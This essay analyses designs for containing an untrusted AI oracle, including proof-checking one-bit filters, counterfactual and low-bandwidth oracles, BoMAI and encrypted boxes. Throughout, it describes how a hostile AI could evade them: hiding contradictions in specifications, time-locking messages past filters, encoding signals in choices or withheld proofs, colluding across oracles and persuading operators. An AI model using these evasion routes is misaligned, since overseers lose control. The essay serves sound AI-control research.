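The condition "budget − spent ≥ 0" would be correct with ordinary subtraction. But Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so Lean defines the result of subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one as 0. If "budget" and "spent" are natural numbers, every possible program satisfies the condition, even one that spends 5,000 euros from a budget of 2,000, because Lean evaluates 2,000 − 5,000 as 0. The correct condition is "spent ≤ budget", which is equivalent to the first in ordinary arithmetic but not with Lean's natural numbers.

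An AI could also make the theorem vacuously true by adding an assumption that no payment can meet, such as that the payment is both above 100 euros and below 50. In a specification hundreds of lines long, the AI could split the contradiction between two distant definitions. This differs from a misleading display of the theorem because the operators read exactly the same statement that the checker processes, but misunderstand it.

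The operators would also have to read a text written by a hostile AI, which the one-bit filter was designed to avoid. In the thread under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a commenter took this idea further and suggested that the AI write a textbook on friendliness, with exercises, to teach people to build a friendly AI themselves. The commenter added sarcastically that everybody knows how hard it is to fool human beings. Christiano replied that he would be very afraid of giving an AI such a powerful channel.

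Ammann's thesis notes that as AI takes over the proving, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people and AI systems write specifications together, and that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. This makes sense if the AI is merely unreliable. The thesis lists as an open question how far such methods depend on the AI being aligned. If a boxed AI might be hostile, the cautious choice is for people to write the specification themselves.

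If the operators use the AI's version of the specification, they can test it by demanding further proofs. They privately list things the specification ought to rule out, such as spending 5,000 euros from a budget of 2,000, and ask for a proof that no program satisfying the specification can do any of them. No such proof exists for the faulty budget condition, and the AI gains nothing by staying silent, because the operators reject the specification unless they receive every proof. They should also ask for an example of a payment that meets all the assumptions, which the AI cannot supply if the assumptions contradict each other.

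These tests work best when people can list the main ways a program could go wrong. For a purchasing program, a few dozen might be enough. To test a definition of friendliness, the operators would have to list the ways a superintelligent mind could harm humanity. If they could do that reliably, they would have little need for the AI's definition.

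## Which problems the filter can help with

Mathematicians have less trouble with specifications than engineers do, because they already state their conjectures precisely. Conjectures therefore suit a one-bit filter well. The standard objection to the filter is that its answers are safe but useless.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In Yudkowsky's dialogue about the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, Alice proposes a one-bit box, and Bob grants that it might work. But when she suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how the answer would save the world.

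Bob is thinking of the danger from other AIs. While one group keeps its AI in a box, another may build a superintelligence and release it. An AI that could act freely and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from that, at least for a while. Yudkowsky calls an achievement of this size "pivotal". Proving a theorem about prime numbers would not reduce the danger from other AIs. When Alice says the box could advance mathematics in general, Bob answers that people often defend a favourite project this way, as one more contribution to a big pool. Alice calls this unfair, because the box could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years.

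Bob replies that even this would do little for research on AI safety. His example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has worked on the mathematics of AI goals and decisions. Bob says its researchers have almost never spent more than perhaps seven days at a time knowing exactly which theorem they wanted and lacking only the proof. Most of their work went into thinking up the theorems. He says that if they had owned Alice's box from the start, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be only a week or a month ahead.

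The benefit depends on how much of its time a field spends looking for proofs of theorems it has already stated. If that fraction is f, a box that supplied every proof instantly would make the field's research at most about 1/(1 − f) times as fast. When f is 90%, research could go up to ten times as fast. If the box would save only a month in ten years, f is below 1% and the gain is negligible.

Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. For example, the AI might outline a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors without losing its original aims. Bob replies that this would give the AI a rich output channel and many ways to influence future AI designs, and that the AI might hide a deadly trick in the outline. The filter is safe partly because the AI does not choose the theorem, but Bob thinks choosing the theorem is most of the work.

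The figures for MIRI are one person's estimate for a young field whose basic terms were still unsettled. In number theory, by contrast, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians went 167 years without a proof. A boxed AI could have helped them a great deal, but it would not have reduced the danger from other AIs.

### Mathematics, software and engineering

One reply to Bob is that progress in mathematics spreads to other fields. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), AI's growing mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. A one-bit filter can contribute where people have already built on a conjecture. Many theorems have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and a single "yes" to a proof of the hypothesis removes the "if" from all of them. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, according to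 Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Verified software and hardware are a stronger case for the filter. Engineers already use formal verification to confirm that chip designs work, as Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Suppose a company has designed a chip and wants to know whether it always divides correctly. The AI had no part in the design, so it can't have hidden anything there. The company only needs a "yes" from the filter, so it doesn't have to read the proof. If it doesn't get one, it can ask instead for a proof that some division gives the wrong result. A "yes" to that would show that the chip has a fault, but not where the fault is.

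*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* goes further and proposes getting specialised, readable and verifiable programs from an untrusted AI. People would use these to verify more ambitious programs, gradually expanding the set of trusted tools. The post does not claim to have a watertight plan. A commenter replied that finding the right specification is one of the hardest parts of formal verification, and is harder to delegate to an unfriendly AI than the proof is.

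Some useful programs do have short specifications. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel for Lean that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of False unless the compiler or runtime introduces an error. To guard against such errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm.

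A filter's operators need this kind of tool, and an AI did much of the work. But Claude was not a boxed AI presumed hostile. The theorem also shows only that the kernel doesn't accept false proofs, so a hostile author could have written a kernel that satisfied it but rejected certain valid proofs.

The boldest claims come from the 2022 post that proposed the IP-oracle. It grades several uses by whether they are possible and whether they would be pivotal:

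- Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security flaws and breaking codes are all "pretty clearly possible" but probably not pivotal.
- Better AI designs are probably possible but not pivotal.
- AI systems that people can interpret may or may not be possible, and might be pivotal.
- Nanotechnology would clearly be pivotal, but may not be possible.

The argument for using the filter on nanotechnology is that physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws, so people might be able to specify a molecular machine formally and ask for a design. One commenter objected that a "yes" would show only that a design exists. The reply, which answers the objection, was that further questions can recover the design itself. But somebody would still have to write the specification, and formal statements about the physical world are hard to get right even for simple machines.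 The post's author claimed no expertise on how hard it would be to specify a molecular machine.

Only one use in this list would clearly meet Bob's standard, and it might be impossible. Some of the uses that are clearly possible would help attackers. The filter protects people from the AI's choices, but not from operators who want to break into other people's computers. According to the post, investment in making AI more powerful would probably increase if the public learned about such a capable AI.

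### Three tests for a problem

Whether a problem suits the filter depends on whether people can state it formally before the AI runs, whether a program can check an answer, and how much information has to leave the box for the answer to be useful.

| Problem | Can people state it formally beforehand? | Can a program check an answer? | What has to leave the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conjecture | Yes | Yes, if the answer comes with a proof | One bit, or the whole proof if people want its ideas |
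| A verified program | Yes, for the behaviour people think to specify | Yes, if the program comes with a proof | The program, or only its results if it runs inside the box |
| A drug molecule | In part, such as how strongly it binds to a protein in a model | The calculation, but not the effect on patients | The molecule's structure, often under a hundred characters |
| A policy recommendation | Rarely, apart from details such as whether a budget adds up | No | One bit for a choice between two policies, or a long document |
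| A new theory | No, because the theory supplies the definitions | Its derivations, but not whether it is true or worth having | A long text that people must read and understand |

A short answer doesn't help if nobody can check it. Before she thinks of theorems, Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. The answer takes one bit, as it would for a conjecture. But no program can check it, so the AI is free to pick either policy, and Bob warns that the AI could be steering people towards a hostile AI.

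The drug is a borderline case. Aspirin takes 24 characters in a common chemical notation, or 192 bits at eight bits per character, so very little has to leave the box. A program can also repeat a calculation of how strongly the molecule binds to a chosen protein. But it can't check whether the molecule damages the liver after five years, and a hostile AI could search for a molecule that does. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

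A new theory fails all three tests. Before Church, Turing and others defined computation in the 1930s, nobody could have written a formal question whose answer was their definition. A checker can confirm what follows from a definition, but not whether the definition captures anything important. Much of MIRI's work was developing new theories, which explains why Yudkowsky expected so little from the box.

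Some problems may pass the first test later, as more mathematics becomes available in formal language. Mehta reports that AI agents from the company Axiom Math have translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Once a subject has formal definitions, people can put questions about it to a filter. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI's role but warns that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. A filter's operators have another reason for care, because an untrusted AI that writes the definitions partly determines what the theorem says.

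### The manuscripts of October 2026

AI systems were proving important theorems well before the end of 2026. At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs for all ten had no unfinished steps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to the company's AI and says that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

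On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection from another, unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, an algebra question from the 1940s.

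About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If a sound kernel accepts one of these proofs, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms. As Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, this doesn't make the theorem new or important. It also doesn't show that the manuscript and the Lean code contain the same argument. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came with both a manuscript and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but not in the way the paper describes.

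A filter's operators write the theorem before the AI starts, whereas in the October release OpenAI published the formal statements together with the proofs, so somebody has to check that each statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, explains that people should run several tests before relying on Lean code from an AI. As of 12 November, nobody had done this systematically for that release.

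The other 58% of the main results had only a written argument, which specialists have to read before anyone can rely on it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three the next day, and none of them had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 more because of problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum because it counts only the problems found early.

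The later assessments are mixed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries mainly about the results with no Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

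Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. These correspond to a filter's "no" answers. Such a list would give mathematicians some idea of which problems are hard, but only if the model tried its best, which they couldn't assume of a hostile AI.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, giving a framework used throughout particle physics a firm mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders therefore received one bit of information, as they would from a filter, but they had no checker to inspect.

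### A "yes" on the Riemann hypothesis

Then, on November 20th, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved Alice's own example, the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in the proof.

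The checks were much like those of a one-bit filter. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that the submission proved exactly this statement. Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the proof in a format that could not run any code. Maier notes that some of the longest checks were still running on 22 November, but none had rejected anything.

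This case shows how much a checker's "yes" is worth when nobody can read the proof. It did not test the whole design, because Alpöge had guided Claude, nobody treated Claude as hostile, and the proof is public. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the checker's verdict as the closest thing to confirmation that anyone can offer for now. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that there is still no readable explanation of the argument, and Alpöge admits he does not fully understand it.

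International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became theorems at once, but that the proof has no immediate practical applications. The answer also surprised nobody. If mathematicians already thought the hypothesis 95% likely to be true, learning that it is true gave them only −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits, of information. James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true.

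### What these results do to the objection

Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the AI being weak. Bob accepts that the box could advance parts of mathematics by decades, so he could accept every one of these proofs and still ask how they would save the world. The October manuscripts and the Riemann proof don't make other AIs less dangerous, but they do refute the milder complaint that a one-bit filter would rarely return "yes" on any question people care about.

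Mathematicians could also read the October manuscripts, find the mistakes and look for methods to use elsewhere, which a strict filter would have prevented. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote of the Riemann hypothesis, "Now the work on RH can begin." He meant the work of understanding the proof, which is impossible if the operators have wiped the disk. OpenAI also announced in October a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve a certain problem. Programmers would have learned from a bare "yes" that the limit was wrong, but they would have had to read the proof to find out whether it contained a faster method.

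Choosing the questions may be the hardest part for a filter to replace. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems in the release, which were very specialised or contradicted what experts expected. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If they are right, AI can now do some of the work that Yudkowsky considered most valuable, but a strict filter rules out using this ability because the AI must not choose the theorem. That would make the objection stronger than when he wrote the dialogue.

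When proofs take little effort to get, the filter can partly help researchers who don't know which theorem they need, because they can ask about many. Suppose they have thought of 20 possible definitions of a tiling agent and 50 properties that a good definition should have. They can ask whether each definition has each property, which makes 1,000 questions, and adopt the definition with the most "yes" answers. The AI never proposes a definition. At three hours per question, this takes 3,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which many machines can share.

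But the answers can carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text, and the AI can lower any definition's score by withholding proofs. If it prefers a dangerous definition that has 30 of the properties, it only has to prove fewer than 30 for each of the others. The researchers would be safe only if they were willing to use any of the 20 definitions.

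## Other ways of boxing an oracle

An oracle behind a proof-checking filter cannot answer questions such as how much profit a company will make next year or which of ten research projects to fund, because no formal proof settles them. Several other designs let a boxed oracle answer such questions, but people then have to trust something the filter does not rely on, such as their own judgement or the AI's motives.

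The designs can be compared by what people must trust, what leaves the box, what the AI can still choose, and which problems each design can handle.

### An isolated oracle with a human reader

*Thinking inside the box* analyses the simplest design, in which an AI on a physically isolated computer writes text and a person reads it. The AI can write anything, so the reader has to recognise a dangerous answer without being persuaded by it.

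The companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, recommends simple barriers over clever ones. An AI might hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light, but without limbs it can't kick down a wall. Giving the AI less information offers only limited protection, because a superintelligent AI could infer a great deal from the questions alone, and people couldn't tell how much they had revealed. A proof-checking filter has the same weakness, since the AI can learn something from the theorem about the people who chose it.

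People can test whether the oracle is honest by asking it only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time, then thoroughly checking a random sample of the answers. They must pick the sample after the oracle has answered, because if it could work out which questions they would check, it might be honest only on those.

If people check 1,000 of an oracle's answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than three answers in a thousand are wrong. But an oracle that gave 100 false answers to a million questions would still have a 90% chance of passing, and one false answer on an important subject might be enough to do harm. A proof checker tests every submission instead of a sample. The sampling test also misses answers that are true but manipulative.

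People can also ask several different oracles the same question, as they can with provers. A lie then works only if all the oracles tell it. Negozio's protocol has boxed superintelligences check one another's proofs, so it relies on the AIs' judgement, whereas a proof-checking filter relies on a program that people can inspect.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it would gain nothing by manipulating its readers.

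1. People ask for a number that somebody will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle answers, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an erasure, and it happens only rarely.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of 0 and then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true number and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

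The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true number, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score. The score must be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle expects the highest score when it reports its honest expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 loses 4 points on average and an answer of 8 loses 8.

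Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the oracle's predictions. If people read the prediction, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The table compares the counterfactual oracle with an ordinary one, which is scored on answers people have read. In this example, the company would make 6 if nobody read a prediction, the score is 100 − (F − o)², and 1% of answers are erased.

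| Answer | Profit if people read it | Ordinary oracle's reward | Counterfactual oracle's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 96.76 | 1.00 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 98.83 | 0.97 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 100 | 0.80 |

The ordinary oracle does best by announcing 10.5, a self-fulfilling prophecy, while the counterfactual oracle does best by answering 6. The counterfactual oracle also gains nothing from a message that would persuade people to release it. If people read the message, the operators have already switched the oracle off with a reward of 0. If the message is erased, nobody reads it, and it scores poorly as a prediction.

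The drawback is that the company will not make 6 once people have read the answer. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the companies' profits perfectly when nobody read its answers, but its predictions remained wrong when people did. This is an advantage for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to keep it from coming true. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

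The automated system must be able to score the answer after an erasure. "Will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if people test the treatment even when they haven't seen the oracle's answer. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could foresee this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer, so self-fulfilling prophecies could return.

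A counterfactual oracle can give long answers, and it can answer several questions at once, with the sum of their scores as its reward. But it is safe only if that reward is its only goal and the automated scoring system resists manipulation. Christiano's rewards and punishments for genies needed a similar assumption about motives, and he eventually gave up that scheme.

A proof checker could score answers to mathematical questions. It would reward all valid proofs equally, so the reward would neither encourage nor discourage proofs that contain a harmful message. A one-bit filter avoids this problem by discarding the proof.

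### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits what the oracle can say. People write a list of answers they believe are safe, and the oracle picks one. If they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can allow every message shorter than that.

Suppose the list contains five companies and people want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward is

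R = (n − r)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's final rank. With n = 5, the oracle gets 1 for the best company, 0.5 for the third and 0 for the last.

An oracle can make a prediction come true by giving it, if people read the prediction before the outcome is settled. For example, if the oracle predicts that certain shares will rise, investors who trust it will buy them and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. A question about which of five asteroids will pass closest to Earth meets this condition because the prediction doesn't affect the asteroids' paths.

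The reward can depend on human judgement, which lets the oracle answer questions that can't be stated formally. For example, to find the most promising research project on a list, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They don't have to define "better" in advance.

The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using a different oracle for each answer can create the same problem. Suppose people consider any message of up to five bits safe but need a ten-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half before they run the second oracle. But if they can judge only the complete answer,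 each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit if it led to their release.

The one-bit filter resembles a low-bandwidth oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no". However, the low-bandwidth oracle can give either answer whether or not it is true, and people rely on the reward to keep it honest. An AI behind a filter can get a "yes" only by supplying a proof, regardless of its goals.

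### Sealing the operator in with the AI

The main danger with human readers is what an AI might persuade them to do outside the box. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore propose locking the operator in a room with the AI. Their system, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), is myopic in that it tries to maximise only the reward for the current session, or episode.

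At each step, BoMAI shows the operator a text of limited length. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its only door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer records a reward of 0 for every remaining step and then ends the episode before the door opens.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and after 12 of them BoMAI persuades the operator to go out and build it a robot. BoMAI can then earn at most 12 points instead of 20, and the robot comes too late to affect any of them. Power in the outside world is therefore useless to BoMAI. It can still benefit from persuading the operator to type higher rewards, but that happens inside the room.

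Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. As BoMAI learns how the world works, it might come to believe that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually contains. If nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does. BoMAI would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the memory.

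Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, needing ten extra cells cuts a model's starting weight to about a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. A model in which the AI's actions affect its reward through the outside world during the episode has to keep track of that world as well as the room. This should take more memory than treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

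Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate harmful models always need more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the real situation. The evidence for this assumption is thin: among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes harmless.

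The other main result is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, which become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn from them. Nobody could run BoMAI, however, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can adopt its safety features.

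Even a harmless BoMAI is optimized to be convincing, so its answers are correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal, so that operators gradually become better judges. They don't consider deception dangerous here, because BoMAI has no plans for the outside world. But a convincing wrong answer could still cause harm, for example if the operator builds a bridge from a faulty design.

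A program can replace the operator for simple tasks, as *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, also notes. The program could be a proof checker that gives a reward of 1 for a valid proof. Myopia would then complement the filter, because an AI that cared only about the current episode would have no reason to withhold a proof to benefit later episodes. Even if the AI turned out not to be myopic, every "yes" would still be true.

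### Running the AI under encryption

All these designs assume that the AI cannot leak information through the walls of its box. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes an encrypted box, which is meant to secure that assumption with encryption as well as physical barriers.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that it cannot read. Suppose you want a computer to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. You add a secret random number to each, say 40 to the 3 and 25 to the 4, and send it 43 and 29. It returns their sum, 72. You subtract 40 and 25 and get 7. This method works only for addition. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation, including running an AI, and Craig Gentry had found a way to do it shortly before Christiano wrote his post.

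An encrypted box with an output filter works as follows.

1. The operators encrypt the AI and its data and run it on a computer that doesn't have the key.
2. The AI produces an answer, which is also encrypted.
3. The operators destroy the AI.
4. They run the filter on the encrypted answer, which gives an encrypted "yes" or "no".
5. They decrypt that one bit.
6. If it is "yes", they may decrypt the answer too. A strict one-bit filter leaves out this step.

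This should contain the AI because, if the encryption is secure, running the AI has no effect that anybody without the key could detect by a feasible computation. Suppose the AI's computer gave off heat or radio waves that revealed something about what it was doing. An observer could then tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program without having the key, which would break the encryption.

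That security rests on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. It also depends on keeping the key secret, but a computer that uses the key may give off radiation that reveals part of it. Christiano suggests that extremely cautious operators do calculations with the key on a quantum computer.

The biggest obstacle is speed. At the 2024 estimate of a 1,000- to 1,000,000-fold slowdown, ten minutes of computation would take between about a week and 19 years. Special chips would not remove most of this slowdown. *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI* attributes it mainly to the many extra operations that encryption requires, rather than to ordinary processors performing them inefficiently.

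The encrypted box and the proof-checking filter complement each other. Encryption prevents the AI from leaking information while it runs, but a persuasive letter from the AI is just as persuasive once decrypted. Christiano's main caveat was that the operators need an automatic way to screen the output that leaves the AI no room to do harm. A one-bit filter does this but can't stop leaks through heat or radio waves, which encryption prevents.

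Encryption also helps the filter in two other ways. The computer cannot detect whether an encrypted program has finished, so the operators have to fix the number of steps in advance, and the AI can't send a signal by varying how long it runs. And if the AI exploits a memory error in the checker, it takes over only an encrypted simulation, not the real computer. It could still cause a false "yes", but it couldn't send more than the one bit that the operators decrypt.

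### Splitting the AI between three computers

In July 2026, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s in which several computers work on data that none of them can read. The proposal does not assume that any mathematical problem is hard, so it would work even against an observer with unlimited computing power.

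The method works because two points determine a straight line but one does not. To hide the number 5, the operators pick a random line that passes through 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. They give one computer the line's height at x = 1, another its height at x = 2 and another its height at x = 3. These heights are called shares. In practice the numbers come from a finite system, where a single share is equally likely to have any value, whatever the secret is. In this example, the operators hide 2 with the line 2 + 4x.

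| Computer | Share of 5 | Share of 2 | Sum of shares | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |
| x = 2 | 11 | 10 | 21 | 110 |
| x = 3 | 14 | 14 | 28 | 196 |

Each computer adds its two shares and, separately, multiplies them. The sums lie on the line 7 + 7x, which equals 5 + 2 = 7 at x = 0. The products lie on the curve 10 + 26x + 12x², which equals 5 × 2 = 10 at x = 0. The computers have added and multiplied the secrets without learning them.

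Any program can be built from additions and multiplications of this kind. But it takes three points to determine a curve like this, so two computers are not enough to run every program this way. Further multiplications would require even more points, so after multiplying, the computers exchange masked numbers that turn the curve back into a line with the same height at x = 0.

The post reports a test of the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules and can in principle carry out any computation. The protected version ran about three times slower than the ordinary one, far less than a factor of 1,000. But the test kept all three sets of shares on one machine, so it didn't include the delays of sending messages between distant computers. At the speed of light, a message takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so over that distance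 a program with a billion multiplications that had to happen one after another would spend nearly an hour on these exchanges. A large AI model also needs much more computation than a grid of cells.

The computers need to be far apart because anyone who obtains two shares of a number can calculate it. According to the post, researchers have confirmed that hidden signals can travel as far as 87.5 metres between computers, and some have got through Faraday cages. The author suggests placing the computers at least a kilometre apart but admits that this may not be enough. With more than three computers, the protocol could survive leaks between some of them. The simple version in the post also assumes that every computer follows the protocol.

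The author previously recommended a quantum form of homomorphic encryption that was supposed to offer perfect secrecy, but later found what appears to be a flaw in it. A published security proof is therefore not enough reason to run a dangerous AI, at least until a machine has checked the proof.

The new proposal needs an output filter as much as Christiano's did, because whoever combines the final shares receives everything the AI wrote. To prevent this, the three computers can also run the proof checker on their shares, and the operators can combine only the shares of the checker's "yes" or "no".

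### Filters that look for harm

Companies often use a second, smaller AI model to screen their language models' output. This content filter blocks text it classifies as harmful and lets everything else through. If used on a boxed AI, it would allow answers to almost any question.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that such filters cannot always work. In one theorem, they show that for some language models, a filter cannot distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs significantly faster than the model.

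The theorem about outputs matters more for a boxed AI. For any language model and prompt, there is a second model of similar speed that produces harmful outputs, and no efficient filter can distinguish these from the first model's answers to that prompt. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These can be created quickly but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. A model can lock a harmful message inside one and hide the puzzle in an innocent-looking text. A filter that has a few seconds to inspect the text can't find the message, but a reader outside may have months to solve the puzzle.

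In the theorem about outputs, "harmful" refers to the text's eventual effect on the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. If people could easily recognise harmful text, a filter would be easy to build. Ball and colleagues conclude that ultimately the only way to judge an output's harm is "to execute it in the world".

These proofs show only that some models can defeat every efficient filter, not that ordinary models do. This may be a remote worry for a chatbot. But people box an AI because they fear it might be hostile and extremely capable, so they should assume it would defeat the filter if it could.

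The result doesn't apply to a one-bit filter, because it tests whether the text proves the chosen theorem, not whether the text is harmful. A checker can do this quickly because the AI has to write out every step. The filter rejects all other text, including harmless text, whereas a content filter that did this would be useless. If a valid proof contains a time-locked message, the filter discards the message along with the proof.

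Checking proofs or programs before releasing them only partly avoids the limits of a content filter, because the AI can hide a message in its choice among valid submissions. With 10,000 free choices between two equally good instructions, it could encode a time-lock puzzle of 10,000 bits. Operators who screen valid programs for such messages are using a content filter again. They have to remove the AI's choices instead, for example by asking a question with only one acceptable answer.

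The operators could also demand a proof that the program is harmless. The AI would then have to do the difficult computation, so the filter's limited running time would no longer matter. But the operators would have to define "harmless" formally, and in the theorem about outputs, harm depends on what eventually happens in the world. Demanding a proof therefore removes the difficulty of finding hidden harm only where people can define harm precisely.

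### The designs compared

Every design in the table also depends on the box having no leaks, although encryption makes some leaks harmless.

| Design | What people must trust | What leaves the box | What the AI can still choose | Problems it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit filter | The checker and the axioms | One bit per question | Whether to submit a proof it has | Questions with a formal statement |
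| Isolated oracle with a human reader | The reader's judgement | Any text | The whole text | Any question whose answer the reader can judge |
| Counterfactual oracle | The AI's interest in its reward alone, and the scoring system | Predictions of any length | Any answer, though only accuracy earns a reward | Predictions that somebody can score later |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | The safety of every listed answer, and the AI's interest in its current reward alone | One item from a list | Any item on the list | Questions with few possible answers, if people can judge the results |
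| Sealed operator | The AI's myopia and the assumption about memory | Whatever the operator remembers or carries out | Any text up to the length limit | Tasks that the operator can judge inside the room |
| Encrypted box alone | The encryption and the secrecy of the key, or the separation of the three computers | Whatever the operators decrypt | The content of the decrypted output | Any computation that is still affordable after the slowdown |
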